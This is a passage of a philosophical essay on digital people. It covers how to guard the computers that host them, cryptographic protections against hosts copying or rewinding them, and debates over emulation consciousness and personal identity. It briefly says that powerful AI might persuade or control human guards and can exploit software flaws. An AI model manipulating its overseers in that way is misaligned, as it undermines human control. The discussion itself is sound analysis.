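A state could guard many more machines and pursue stolen copies across a whole country. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any computer, including private ones, that can house digital minds. But a government with that much access would have the powers that Karnofsky fears. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose that several groups in society jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI security force, so that nobody can use it to stage a coup.

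AI could also be the guard. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two rival states could build one together and inspect it, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. It might be safer for the less skilled side to design the bot and the more skilled side to check it, if the less skilled side could build one good enough. A treaty bot also runs on a computer, so somebody has to guard that computer, or the bot has to guard itself.

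### Whether the guards must be biological

The four premises support having someone trustworthy control matter, but they don't require that person to have a living brain. To conclude that some people must stay biological, we need a further premise, that only biological people can be relied on to keep control, or at least that guards would be much less reliable without them.

Nobody can copy or rewind a living brain, which supports this premise. Suppose a thief wants a guard to open a data centre. The thief can try one bribe or one lie on a biological guard, and if it fails the guard may call the police. But a thief who has stolen a copy of a digital guard can try a million approaches on it, rewinding it after each refusal, and then try the successful one on the real guard. If the employer had copied one excellent guard for every door, the same approach might work on all of them.

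Controlling biological people by force also requires the cooperation of many people. Hanson explains on Overcoming Bias that governments fall when people holding a large enough share of local military power coordinate a rebellion. A dictator with human soldiers has to keep thousands of different people obedient, while one whose army consists of copies of a single mind has to win over only that mind. Human soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders, though. The difference also comes partly from variety rather than biology, so a thousand unrelated digital guards might be nearly as hard to corrupt as a thousand humans.

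Another reason to include biological people is that they are vulnerable to different things. A software flaw that disabled every digital guard would not harm the biological ones, while a pandemic would spare the digital ones. Suppose each disaster has a one in ten chance of happening in a given century. If the two are unrelated, the chance of losing both kinds of guard is one in a hundred. The chance would be higher if an enemy could both write malicious software and design a disease, but two kinds of guard would still be safer than one.

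The first objection to using biological guards is that they die easily. A bullet or an infection can kill one permanently, whereas a digital guard can leave backups at many sites. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so one whose robot was blown up would lose very little. But each backup is another file that could be stolen, and a thief needs only one to study the guard over a million tries.

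Speed is a more serious problem. According to Scientific American's review of Hanson's book, a single uploaded brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity would be unlikely to keep up. People running a thousand times faster than a biological guard would live through about eleven months during the guard's eight-hour shift. They could plan a coup, carry it out and remove the evidence before the next guard arrived.

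Bostrom and Shulman consider what would happen if wars and revolutions stayed as frequent as they have been historically, but in the subjective time of digital people. If digital people ran a thousand times faster than humans and had one upheaval per subjective century, an upheaval would come about every five weeks. A biological guard would face about four hundred of them in a forty-year career. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace, which biological guards could hardly provide on their own.

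Guards would be more useful early on, while emulations were slow. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think its danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, since emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively suggest that defenders may be able to keep computers secure.

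Events since then give less reason for confidence. By 2026, the most capable AI systems could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and they were improving quickly. Physical guards would not be enough, because attackers can break in over the network. Secure hosting may still be possible, since defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

A biological guard could still unplug the network cable or cut the power, and engineers could build a power switch that no program can override. The guard could use the switch without understanding the software. But cutting the power would stop everyone running on the computers, including the people the switch is supposed to protect. If their saved states survived, they might lose only time. The guard also can't tell by looking at a rack of computers whether the people inside are happy or in agony. She would need software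 to find out, and she would have to trust whoever wrote it.

Biological guards could be corrupted too. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AI might easily persuade humans, and that advanced neurological technology might allow fairly precise control of human motivation. Even an honest guard would be a host, with the same powers that make other hosts dangerous. Digital people might reasonably ask why they should trust a biological minority that can turn off their computer any more than a company that owns it, especially if the minority wanted the digital people's land or electricity.

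Biological guards are therefore probably most useful as one group among several, none of which can act alone. For example, changing a data centre's software might require three keys, held by a biological person, a digital person hosted elsewhere and an AI that both had inspected. A thief who could fool copies of the digital keyholder would still need to fool the other two keyholders. This would require perhaps only a few thousand biological people, and everyone else would be free to become digital.

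Those few thousand would have to give up whatever benefits digital life offers. Forcing them to do so would violate their morphological freedom, but plenty of people would probably volunteer because they would rather stay biological anyway. Digital people would also have a reason to pay them well, which might make at least some biological people's incomes more secure.

Giulio Prisco would not wait for such safeguards before uploading. He agrees with Seel that uploads would always be at risk of hacking and abuse, and he would like his own to have strong encryption, a location finder and a self-erase function in case someone stole it. But he compares uploading to the internet, which has done more good than harm even though criminals use it, and concludes, "I prefer risk." An informed adult can reasonably make that choice about his own future, but it is harder to defend when he makes it for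 his copies or for a digital child, who would face the same hosts without having agreed to the risk.

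## Whether encryption and secure hardware could protect a digital person

Guards would matter less if a digital person could live safely on an enemy's computer. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, looks for a way to make that possible by changing her code so that anyone who obtained it could run her only on terms she had set. A commenter on the post describes this as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction. Nobody can build it today, but the idea helps show which of a host's powers better cryptography could remove.

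### A home the host cannot enter

Christiano starts with a virtual home. The person who lives there decides what it looks like, whom she hears and how their words reach her. She may visit a virtual world that someone else runs, but she can limit what it does to her senses and go home at once. Nobody else can alter her mind or her simulated body, and she can pause herself for as long as she likes. She also has private storage and can run her own programs, for example to hold encrypted conversations.

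The hard part is stopping the host from reading and editing the digital person's file. Christiano would treat the person and her virtual home as one program and obfuscate it, which means rewriting the code so that it is unintelligible but behaves as before. The host could still send inputs to the program, but the home would process them first and could keep a scream or a simulated blow from reaching her.

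Ideally, someone who had the obfuscated code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 cryptographers proved that no software can achieve this for every program, so they turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, such as one that doubles a number and one that adds the number to itself, nobody can feasibly tell from the scrambled code which of the two iO was applied to. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier 2020) gives much the same definition.

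Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in 2007 that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. This means the scrambled program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same thing. It doesn't guarantee that a particular secret is safe, so whoever designed the digital person's home would have to prove that separately.

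There is also a mismatch to fix. iO applies to circuits, which turn one input into one output and stop, whereas a person carries on. Call her state at step *t* (her mind and home together) S[t]. Her unprotected program C repeats one operation:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Christiano would replace it with an obfuscated "controller" that contains a secret key. At each step the host gives the controller an encrypted state and an input, and the controller does the following:

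1. It checks that the state carries a signature made with the secret key.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It runs C once, which produces her next state and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then hands it to the host with the output.

Between steps, the host has only an encrypted file. If the host changes any part of the file, the signature no longer matches and the controller won't run it.

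These measures protect only the copies made after the obfuscation. Christiano says he would "hopefully destroy any unprotected copies" of himself, but a brain scan starts out as ordinary data on the scanning company's computers. Someone who uploads would have to trust that company at least once, and a digital child would have to trust her designers in the same way.

### What the protection would cost

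In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano estimates that obfuscating everything would slow a digital person down by a factor of something like ten billion. Hardware that could run an unprotected person at ordinary speed would take more than three centuries to run one second of a protected person's life. He would not be surprised if researchers eventually got the factor down to 2, but he also thinks it plausible that it will end up at 10 or 10,000.

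The table shows what each factor would mean for a digital person who needs one kilowatt without protection, which is the lowest of the earlier estimates. The figures in the last two columns are based on the assumption that extra hardware can make up for the slowdown. This is optimistic because some calculations can't start until others finish.

| Slowdown | Time to live one year on the same hardware | Power needed to live at ordinary speed | Equivalent in average people's total energy use |
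|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 kilowatts | less than one person |
| 10 | 10 years | 10 kilowatts | 4 people |
| 10,000 | 10,000 years | 10 megawatts | 4,000 people |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 billion years | 10 terawatts | 4 billion people |

Reaching the upper rows would require obfuscating as little as possible. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early family of iO methods produced files that grew with at least the fifth power of the program's size, so doubling the program made the file at least 32 times bigger. Christiano would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and have ordinary computers simulate the brain.

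The computers running a digital person could use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Christiano guesses that this would end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Alternatively, the host could run the simulation and attach a proof that it had done so correctly. He thinks this might multiply the computation needed by something closer to 2 than to 100, but the proof wouldn't hide the person's state, which would need separate protection. The host could be allowed to know that the program simulates a brain as long as the brain's contents stay secret, and Christiano thinks that hiding only the contents might add no more than another factor of two.

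Even then, most digital people might go without the protection, which Christiano expects to remain too expensive for them. In Hanson's economy, where competition pushes wages down to little more than the cost of hardware, someone who needed twice as much hardware as her rivals would have trouble finding work. People who had to accept the cheapest host would have the least protection.

### How far obfuscation had come by 2026

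By 2020, cryptographers had shown that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could rest on assumptions they had good reason to believe. Schneier wrote that year that this was an amazing theoretical result but nowhere near practical, because simple calculations would take days.

Sora Suegami leads a small team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, that is trying to build a working version of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only sixteen possible inputs, so a list of sixteen answers could replace the program.

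The early implementation also left out much of the method. In the July slide deck *Diamond iO*, Suegami (2025) explains that the team encrypted a single key instead of the entire circuit. They couldn't prove one component secure and warned that their security settings might be too optimistic. A complete version with safer settings would presumably need more computing resources.

The team's overall design resembles Christiano's. In the project's proposal, Sora and Enrico's *MachinaIO*, the main computation runs under homomorphic encryption, and a small obfuscated circuit checks a proof of the result and then decrypts the result. But the proof is more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits, and in June 2025 the circuit could accept only a few bits of input. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from PSE, the foundation's research group, scheduled the first obfuscation with at least 64 bits of input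 for the third quarter of the year and the start of work on checking proofs for the fourth.

In *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one stage of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, a 36-digit number. That stage now takes a negligible share of the running time, but another stage dominates, and they still describe iO as "far from practical". Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the running times "literally galactic", since with cautious settings they can exceed the lifetime of the universe. But he compares iO with short cryptographic proofs around 2010, before they became usable, and thinks researchers and AI tools could now make it faster by many orders of magnitude.

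Quantum computers may also be a threat. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it remains an open question whether any iO method can withstand them. Cryptographers hope that methods built on lattices will, but the current candidates all depend on new assumptions, many of which other researchers have already broken. This matters more for a digital person than for most secrets. A bank can replace a broken cipher and issue new cards. If a digital person moves to a more secure system, a host who kept her old encrypted file can still wait fifty years for someone to break the encryption, then open a copy of her as she was before the move.

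### Why encryption alone cannot stop rewinding

Even if the obfuscation works perfectly, the host can save the encrypted file on Monday, run it until Friday, and then start again from Monday's copy with different inputs. The controller will accept Monday's state because it has a valid signature. Nothing in the program can reveal that it has already run past Monday, because any record of that would be in the later file. Christiano concludes that a classical computer can't prevent this.

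So Christiano adds a right to a single timeline, meaning that nobody may copy or rewind a person without her permission. His simplest way to enforce it uses a small tamper-resistant device with its own secret key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller accepts an input only if the signed number matches the person's current step. If the host restores a person from step 500 to step 300 and tries a new remark on her, the controller requires a signature with the number 300. The device has already used 300 and can't go back, so the restored copy can't continue. If she wants to make a copy of herself, she can link it to another device.

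A trusted organisation could do the same job remotely, but every input would need a round trip to its computers.

Christiano also describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and can reveal either one, but never both. A hundred of them could stand in for the counter:

1. At each step, the person has a list of 100 devices. She chooses the first list when she is created, and the host supplies each later one at the step before.
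2. The host supplies a new input and a list of 100 fresh devices for the following step.
3. The controller turns both into a string of 100 bits, using a function that makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result.
4. Each bit determines which secret the host must extract from the corresponding device.

If the host rewinds her and tries a different input, at least one bit will differ, and the host will need the other secret from a device that can no longer reveal it. But every step uses up a hundred devices. At one input a second, a person would use more than three billion devices a year, so she would have to receive her inputs in large batches.

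Quantum computers might remove the need to trust a manufacturer. The host's quantum computer would hold a combination of two values, and measuring it would yield one of them and destroy the other. Since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, this combination would serve the same purpose as the two-secret device. Christiano thinks the idea has at least an 85 per cent chance of working, although some of the steps still need an expert. Cryptographers have studied a similar tool called a one-shot signature, made with a quantum key that can sign only one message.

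The quantum version protects a person only after she has set it up, so someone with a copy of her from before then could duplicate it and set up the protection separately for each duplicate. It would also fail against a quantum computer large enough to run her entire home, which Christiano expects someone to build eventually.

### Secure hardware in today's servers

Cloud companies already rent out servers with secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory, so that even the server's operating system can't read it. The processor also signs a statement of which program is running, so that a remote customer can check it. Software alone can't provide a strong form of obfuscation for every program, but *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses trusted hardware to make it practical. A digital person in a good enough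 enclave might avoid most of the overhead in the table.

Today's enclaves are not secure enough to protect a digital person. Researchers keep finding ways to infer an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing. In 2025, several academic teams also defeated the protection on Intel and AMD servers by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory, which requires physical access. Some recovered the keys that processors use to certify what an enclave is running. The manufacturers do not claim that enclaves prevent such attacks.

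That exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, which locks its buildings and would lose customers if its staff attacked the machines. But a digital person's host may be the attacker. Stolen signing keys are especially dangerous because they let a host impersonate a secure machine. A digital person could check the signature, find it valid, and move onto a computer where the host can read everything.

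A device that only counts and signs should be easier to protect than a whole server because it is small and doesn't need a large external memory. A host would still have a strong motive to attack it, since a host who extracted its key could sign any input with any number and rewind her at will.

One reader in the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people* suggests loading a person onto a special chip and then blowing a fuse so that nobody outside can write to her memory. But if outsiders could still read the memory, they could copy her onto an ordinary computer. Even if reading required her consent, she would have no obvious way to tell whether the machine she was being copied to was secure.

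### What a host could still do

Neither encryption nor a counter would stop the host from deleting a person or never running her again. One reader therefore doubts that the scheme helps much, because it matters only if the host would torture her but not delete her, and there may be few such hosts. The reply is that a host who can't exploit her has no reason to acquire her. Without these protections, a company might offer cheap hosting and secretly profit by running its customers as slave labour.

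Preventing a host from rewriting a person's desires is a real benefit, but the host can still extort work from her by threatening not to run her. The reader proposes an outside agency that would regularly check that hosts were running everyone in their care and punish those that weren't. Cryptography can't give the agency the power over hosts that it would need.

The host can also cut her off from other people. She could ignore its messages and stay at home, or pause herself, but staying at home without visitors would be solitary confinement. She could invite a friend in under the same protection, but the slowdowns would multiply. If protection makes a person run 10 times slower, a friend in a protected home inside hers would run 100 times slower than an unprotected person. They would need less computation if each stayed in her own home and they shared a simulated room over an encrypted connection,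 but the host could block the connection. She might make companions from modified copies of herself, but they would also be the host's prisoners.

The host might also persuade a digital person to give it access. Christiano worries that someone could persuade him to hand over his source code. He could deny himself access to it, but he thinks enough persuasion might still get him into trouble. Rewinding would make this much worse, because the host could repeat a conversation until he gave in once.

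Another reader points out that anyone who sees a person's inputs and outputs can train an AI model to predict her. A model that had already learned to imitate people in general might need only a little of her conversation. Even if she had only a single timeline, the host could try a million arguments on the model and use the best one on her, which would achieve much of what rewinding does. As a defence, the reader suggests rewording everything she says to remove traces of her personality, or having her talk only to people who keep few records. Either would make it hard for her to form lasting friendships.

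### Backups and the public ledger

Protection against rewinding also threatens the use of backups, one of the main attractions of digital life. The controller can't distinguish between restoring someone from last year's backup and rewinding her by a year, so if a fire destroys her current state, she can't simply be restarted from the backup.

The controller would still accept the old backup if the backup received exactly the same signed inputs in the same order, because that would repeat her history without changing it. Someone would have to keep every input since the backup was made. On equally fast hardware, catching up on a lost year would take another year, and she would live through all of it again, including the worst parts. A hostile host would probably not hand over the inputs anyway.

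If the counting device breaks, even a perfect copy of her latest state can't continue. She could guard against this by linking a second copy of herself to another device, but that copy could wake up and live separately, and somebody might mistreat it. Alternatively, several trusted parties could certify that the original was lost and authorise restoring her from an old backup. She would lose everything since that backup was made, and if the parties were dishonest, they could rewind her by falsely certifying a loss.

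Another proposal from the discussion uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that nobody can easily rewrite it. The person would regularly post her name and a short code derived from her state, then refuse to continue until other people had added many more entries. If she saw too many posts from versions of herself, she would stop. The host would have to fake the ledger to deceive her, and doing so would take a great deal of computing power. Copies could also leave one another encrypted messages, and hosts that treated people well could build a public reputation.

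The ledger can't reveal exact copies of a digital person, since they would all post the same thing. It also provides a check only when she posts. If she posts once a day, the host can run a thousand versions of her day and let only one make the next post. Posting more often would give the host less time to do this, but she would spend more time waiting. If the ledger adds an entry every ten minutes, someone running a thousand times faster than a human would experience about a week of waiting for each one.

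Obfuscation can't stop copying by itself, and Buterin calls that "exactly the gap that blockchains are well-placed to fill". *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a similar combination of obfuscation and blockchain for private financial and other contracts, with Ethereum keeping the shared record. Several parties carry out the obfuscation together, and it stays secure if at least one of them is honest. The same arrangement could keep the secret key in a digital person's controller away from any single company, although it would not hide the original scan.

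### What someone would still have to guard

Good obfuscation would weaken the argument for physical control, because a host could no longer alter a digital person and would have much less use for stolen copies of her. Preventing the host from rewinding her would also require a trusted device, a trusted organisation or a quantum computer, and even then the host could stop running her. Practical obfuscation doesn't exist, and current enclaves can fail against someone who holds the machine. A digital person created today would therefore need a host she could trust or control of her own hardware, which is Christiano's "plan A".

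If better cryptography made obfuscation practical, her guards would no longer need to control a whole data centre. A friend could keep the counting device and her latest encrypted state at home, while a company ran the heavy computation. The company could switch her off but couldn't rewind her, and if it switched her off, she could move to another company. The friend could stop her by unplugging the device but couldn't read her mind. To rewind her, the two would have to conspire, or the company would have to break into the friend's house.

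## Whether a digital person would be conscious, and whether anyone survives the transfer

Guards and encryption are worth paying for only if the digital person they protect is conscious, which the case for digital life has so far assumed. For a child who has always been digital, only consciousness is in doubt. For the woman of fifty who is thinking of uploading, the digital person who wakes up after her scan must be conscious and must also be her, because creating a different person with her memories, however contented, would not relieve her arthritis. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) likewise divides the question of his own survival into a problem about consciousness and a problem about personal identity.

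Someone is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be them. Presumably a dog is conscious in this sense and a stone is not.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. His main argument is about "fading qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. It runs as follows:

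1. Tiny robots replace one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient behaves as before. If she said yesterday that she was conscious, she says so today.
3. The robots continue until no neurons are left. Along the way her consciousness either vanished suddenly, faded or stayed.
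4. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none.
5. If it faded, there was a stage at which she saw only in black and white, say, but sincerely described a red sunset and noticed nothing wrong.
6. Both of these are hard to believe, so her consciousness probably stayed.

Someone might reply to step 4 that the decisive replacement involved a large piece of brain. Chalmers would then replace that piece in ten smaller parts and ask the question again, repeating this until the decisive part was a single neuron or smaller.

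Step 5 is easier to doubt, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. But they also reason badly about their sight, inventing excuses when they walk into furniture. The patient in the thought experiment reasons as well as ever, which makes it harder to believe that she could be so wrong.

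Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends only on a system's organisation. He thinks simulating that organisation would produce real consciousness, just as simulating a computer produces real computing, even though simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. A related argument leads him to think that a person's experiences would also be of the same kind after the transfer as before.

Karnofsky defends digital consciousness with a version of this argument and with a second one that involves no surgery. *Digital people*, a philosophical essay about his series, quotes both. In the second, someone asks a digital copy of Karnofsky whether he is conscious. The copy would say yes, even after learning that he was running on a computer, just as Karnofsky would if he learned the same about himself. The copy reasons exactly as Karnofsky does from the same facts, so Karnofsky asks what rational basis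 he could have for trusting this reasoning in his own case but not in the copy's.

Karnofsky could answer that he has his experience to go on and the copy may not. But if the copy has no experience and still reaches the same conclusions about it, it is unclear what experience contributes to his own. A biological theorist can reply that pain causes people to talk about pain, while something else causes the copy to, just as a petrol engine and an electric motor can both turn a wheel. This reply is consistent, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't prove that the copy is conscious, but it gives anyone who denies this a reason to explain what the copy lacks.

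Both arguments apply only to systems that work the way a human brain does. A person-like AI has no neurons to replace, and if it learned to talk from human writing, its claim to be conscious may be imitation. This is a problem for the efficiency argument, which is strongest for people whom engineers design from scratch, because the two arguments give the least support for thinking that those people would be conscious.

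### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the surgery could not work as Chalmers describes it. *Digital people* quotes his 2016 paper "Mind, Matter, and Metabolism" and a related talk, in which he says that philosophers invented such cases when they thought of neurons as switches. Neurons send signals, but they are also living cells that take part in the diffusion of small molecules through the brain, and blood flow and gene regulation affect what they do. A chip that copied only the signals would leave all this out. As the robots replaced more neurons, the patient would behave more and more differently, so nobody would have to explain how her experience could change while her behaviour stayed the same.

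Godfrey-Smith doesn't think living matter has a magic ingredient. He allows that something non-biological might be conscious if it did everything neurons do, but he doubts that chips would. *Digital people* describes this view as a fine-grained functionalism.

The essay replies that simulating a brain is different from replacing its parts. A chip in a living brain has to exchange real molecules with its neighbours. In a simulation, the molecules, blood and glial cells are simulated too, and programmers can add any important detail the model leaves out. Godfrey-Smith himself accepts that someone might model all these activities in a system built from scratch. But no obvious series of small steps leads from a living brain to such a simulation, so people who think the simulation would be conscious can't use the fading qualia argument and have to rely on Karnofsky's argument about the copy's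 reasoning.

Emulating a brain in more detail also takes more computing and energy. If Godfrey-Smith is right that the chemistry matters, the emulations most likely to be conscious may be too expensive for almost anyone to run. *Digital people* adds that AI systems that work nothing like brains would probably do most jobs more cheaply and are more likely to lack consciousness.

### Whether only living things can be conscious

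The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that even a very detailed simulation would be enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. A digital computer applies a finite set of rules to symbols, and only the order of the steps matters, so the computation is the same whether it takes a second or a century. Seth argues that brains may also depend on exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that drift between cells. A computer can simulate many of these processes, but usually not exactly. Other biological functions need particular materials. For example, a simulated stomach can't digest a real meal.

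Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's condition to keep it alive, and that conscious experience grows out of this regulation. A program has no metabolism to maintain. According to the introduction to *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Seth, some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Seth would still doubt that simulating a metabolism was the same as having a metabolism.

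Replying to Seth in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological approach but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can support consciousness.

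Kleiner's objection matters most for digital people. If consciousness requires a system that maintains itself, engineers might build one. Seth accepts something like this, since he thinks life need not be carbon-based and doesn't claim that conscious artefacts are impossible. But a machine whose experience depended on its own changing material would be "mortal" in Hinton's sense, so nobody could back it up exactly. On Seth's view, engineers might create artificial people, but those people would lack many of the advantages of being digital.

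A commenter in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a forum discussion, gives the functionalist's reply that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. People can accept both examples and still disagree about which one consciousness resembles.

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, has no doubt that it resembles the hurricane. In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, based on a talk he gave in Vienna in February 2026, he puts the chance that uploading will ever make humans immortal at "basically zero". He argues that scientists describe the brain by picking out patterns from a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical events, and that supporters of uploading mistake these patterns for the mind itself and imagine they could move them to another material. Jaeger compares the neuron-replacement argument to the Ship of Theseus,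 whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. He says this works for a ship because planks are separate parts with well-defined shapes.

The accusation is fair against anyone who assumes that a wiring diagram captures everything important about a brain, but it doesn't rule out that consciousness is a pattern. A novel copied into another notebook is the same novel, not a map of it, and functionalists think minds are like that. Jaeger also complains that no experiment could test computationalism, his name for the view that the mind consists of computations. If so, no experiment could refute it either, and his near-certainty needs other support.

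### A theory on which the hardware matters

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, has more definite implications for digital computers. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a unified whole, meaning that the present state of the whole constrains its past and future in a way that the separate parts would not. A quantity called Φ ("phi") measures this unity, which depends on the causal connections between the physical parts, whatever program they are running.

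The cortex has a high Φ because its neurons affect one another through dense connections. An ordinary processor has far more limited connections, so integrated information theory treats it as many tiny systems, each with almost no Φ. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch concluded in 2015 that a computer would experience almost nothing, even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

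Under the theory, a chip with a physical circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse might have a Φ close to a brain's, even though it contains no living cells. The theory therefore has different implications for two versions of Chalmers's surgery. If the chips sit in the patient's skull and connect to one another as her neurons did, she could remain conscious. But if the robots move each neuron's processing to a computer by radio, as Chalmers also suggests, her experience would disappear even though she would go on saying that nothing had changed. Supporters of the theory accept this result, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

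They accept other strange results too. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious. Many researchers take this as a reason to reject the theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. The theory is too controversial to rule out conscious software, but it can give someone a reason to choose hardware with more brain-like connections.

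### What evidence could change anyone's mind

Nobody can measure consciousness directly, and an accurate emulation would say the same things whether or not it felt anything. Some of these views still make predictions that researchers could test.

Godfrey-Smith's view is the easiest to test because he expects behaviour to change. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced some patients' brains with chips that copied only the neurons' signals. If the patients kept behaving normally, he would be wrong about how much the chemistry matters. If they became confused or said that colours were fading, the chips would not be doing the neurons' job, and Chalmers's argument would not apply to them. Emulations of flies and mice could provide evidence sooner, by showing how much detail a model needs to match a living animal's brain activity. If neurons turned out to do something that no computer can calculate,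 functionalists who hope to upload would have reason to doubt that it could work.

Seth's view is much harder to test. If a drug changed the metabolism of a patient's neurons but left all their signals exactly as they were, she would report nothing unusual, whatever happened to her experience, because those signals control the muscles she speaks with. Any evidence for the view would have to be indirect, for example if the best explanation of sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury needed metabolism as well as signals.

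Integrated information theory makes predictions about ordinary brains, so experiments can support or weaken it before anyone builds an emulation. In a study of 256 people published in 2025, its supporters and those of a rival theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The back of the cortex carried information about what people saw, as integrated information theory predicted, but researchers did not find the sustained synchronised activity it also predicted there. The rival theory failed some of its tests too.

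### What the public believes

The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were confident that digital minds are possible in principle, but the public seems far more sceptical about emulations. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Lucius Caviola, who has studied these attitudes with Ali Ladak, discusses how people deny consciousness even to perfect whole-brain emulations.

People can be more willing to attribute consciousness to chatbots. In a study published in 2024, 67 per cent of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some experience. Different questions and samples may explain part of the contrast, but anyone who thinks that resembling a brain is good evidence of consciousness would expect chatbots to be the weaker candidates. People's behaviour may not match their beliefs either. PRISM reports that people in economic games refuse to "harm" AI systems even when they say the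 systems aren't conscious.

Some scepticism about digital consciousness may come from beliefs about the soul rather than about computers. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to treat consciousness as non-physical. Someone who thinks feeling happens in the soul has no reason to expect a copy of the brain to feel anything.

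Chalmers expects opinion to change once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. If a man's sister jokes and complains as she always did, he will find it hard to believe that she feels nothing. This prediction is probably right, but he would be just as convinced that she had feelings if she had none.

### Three ways to make the transfer

Even if emulations are conscious, the woman of fifty still has to ask whether one of them would be her. Chalmers describes three ways to make the transfer. In destructive uploading, technicians slice and scan her brain, then run a model built from the scans. In gradual uploading, tiny robots replace her neurons one at a time. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner far better than any now in prospect reads her brain without damaging it. She goes home, and an emulation of her wakes up on a computer.

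Even a perfect copy of a person might not be that person. If a woman had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would feel as she does, but shooting the woman would still kill her.

Non-destructive uploading leaves the original brain intact, so it produces two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is the original Dave and should keep his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. If it couldn't, destructive uploading would kill Dave and leave a copy.

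Whether this is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The table shows what three common theories imply, assuming the emulation is conscious.

| What a person's survival requires | Gradual | Destructive | Non-destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain or body that stays intact (biological theory) | She dies along the way | She dies | She survives as the biological person |
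| Memories and character that continue in the right way (psychological theory) | She survives | She survives | Both people have a claim to be her |
| Someone who continues her more closely than anyone else does (closest-continuer theory) | She survives | She survives as the emulation | She survives as the biological person |

The closest-continuer theory avoids having two Daves, but it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If a technician forgets to destroy Dave's original brain, the theory implies that DigiDave is not Dave, even though he feels and remembers exactly what he would have if the brain had been destroyed.

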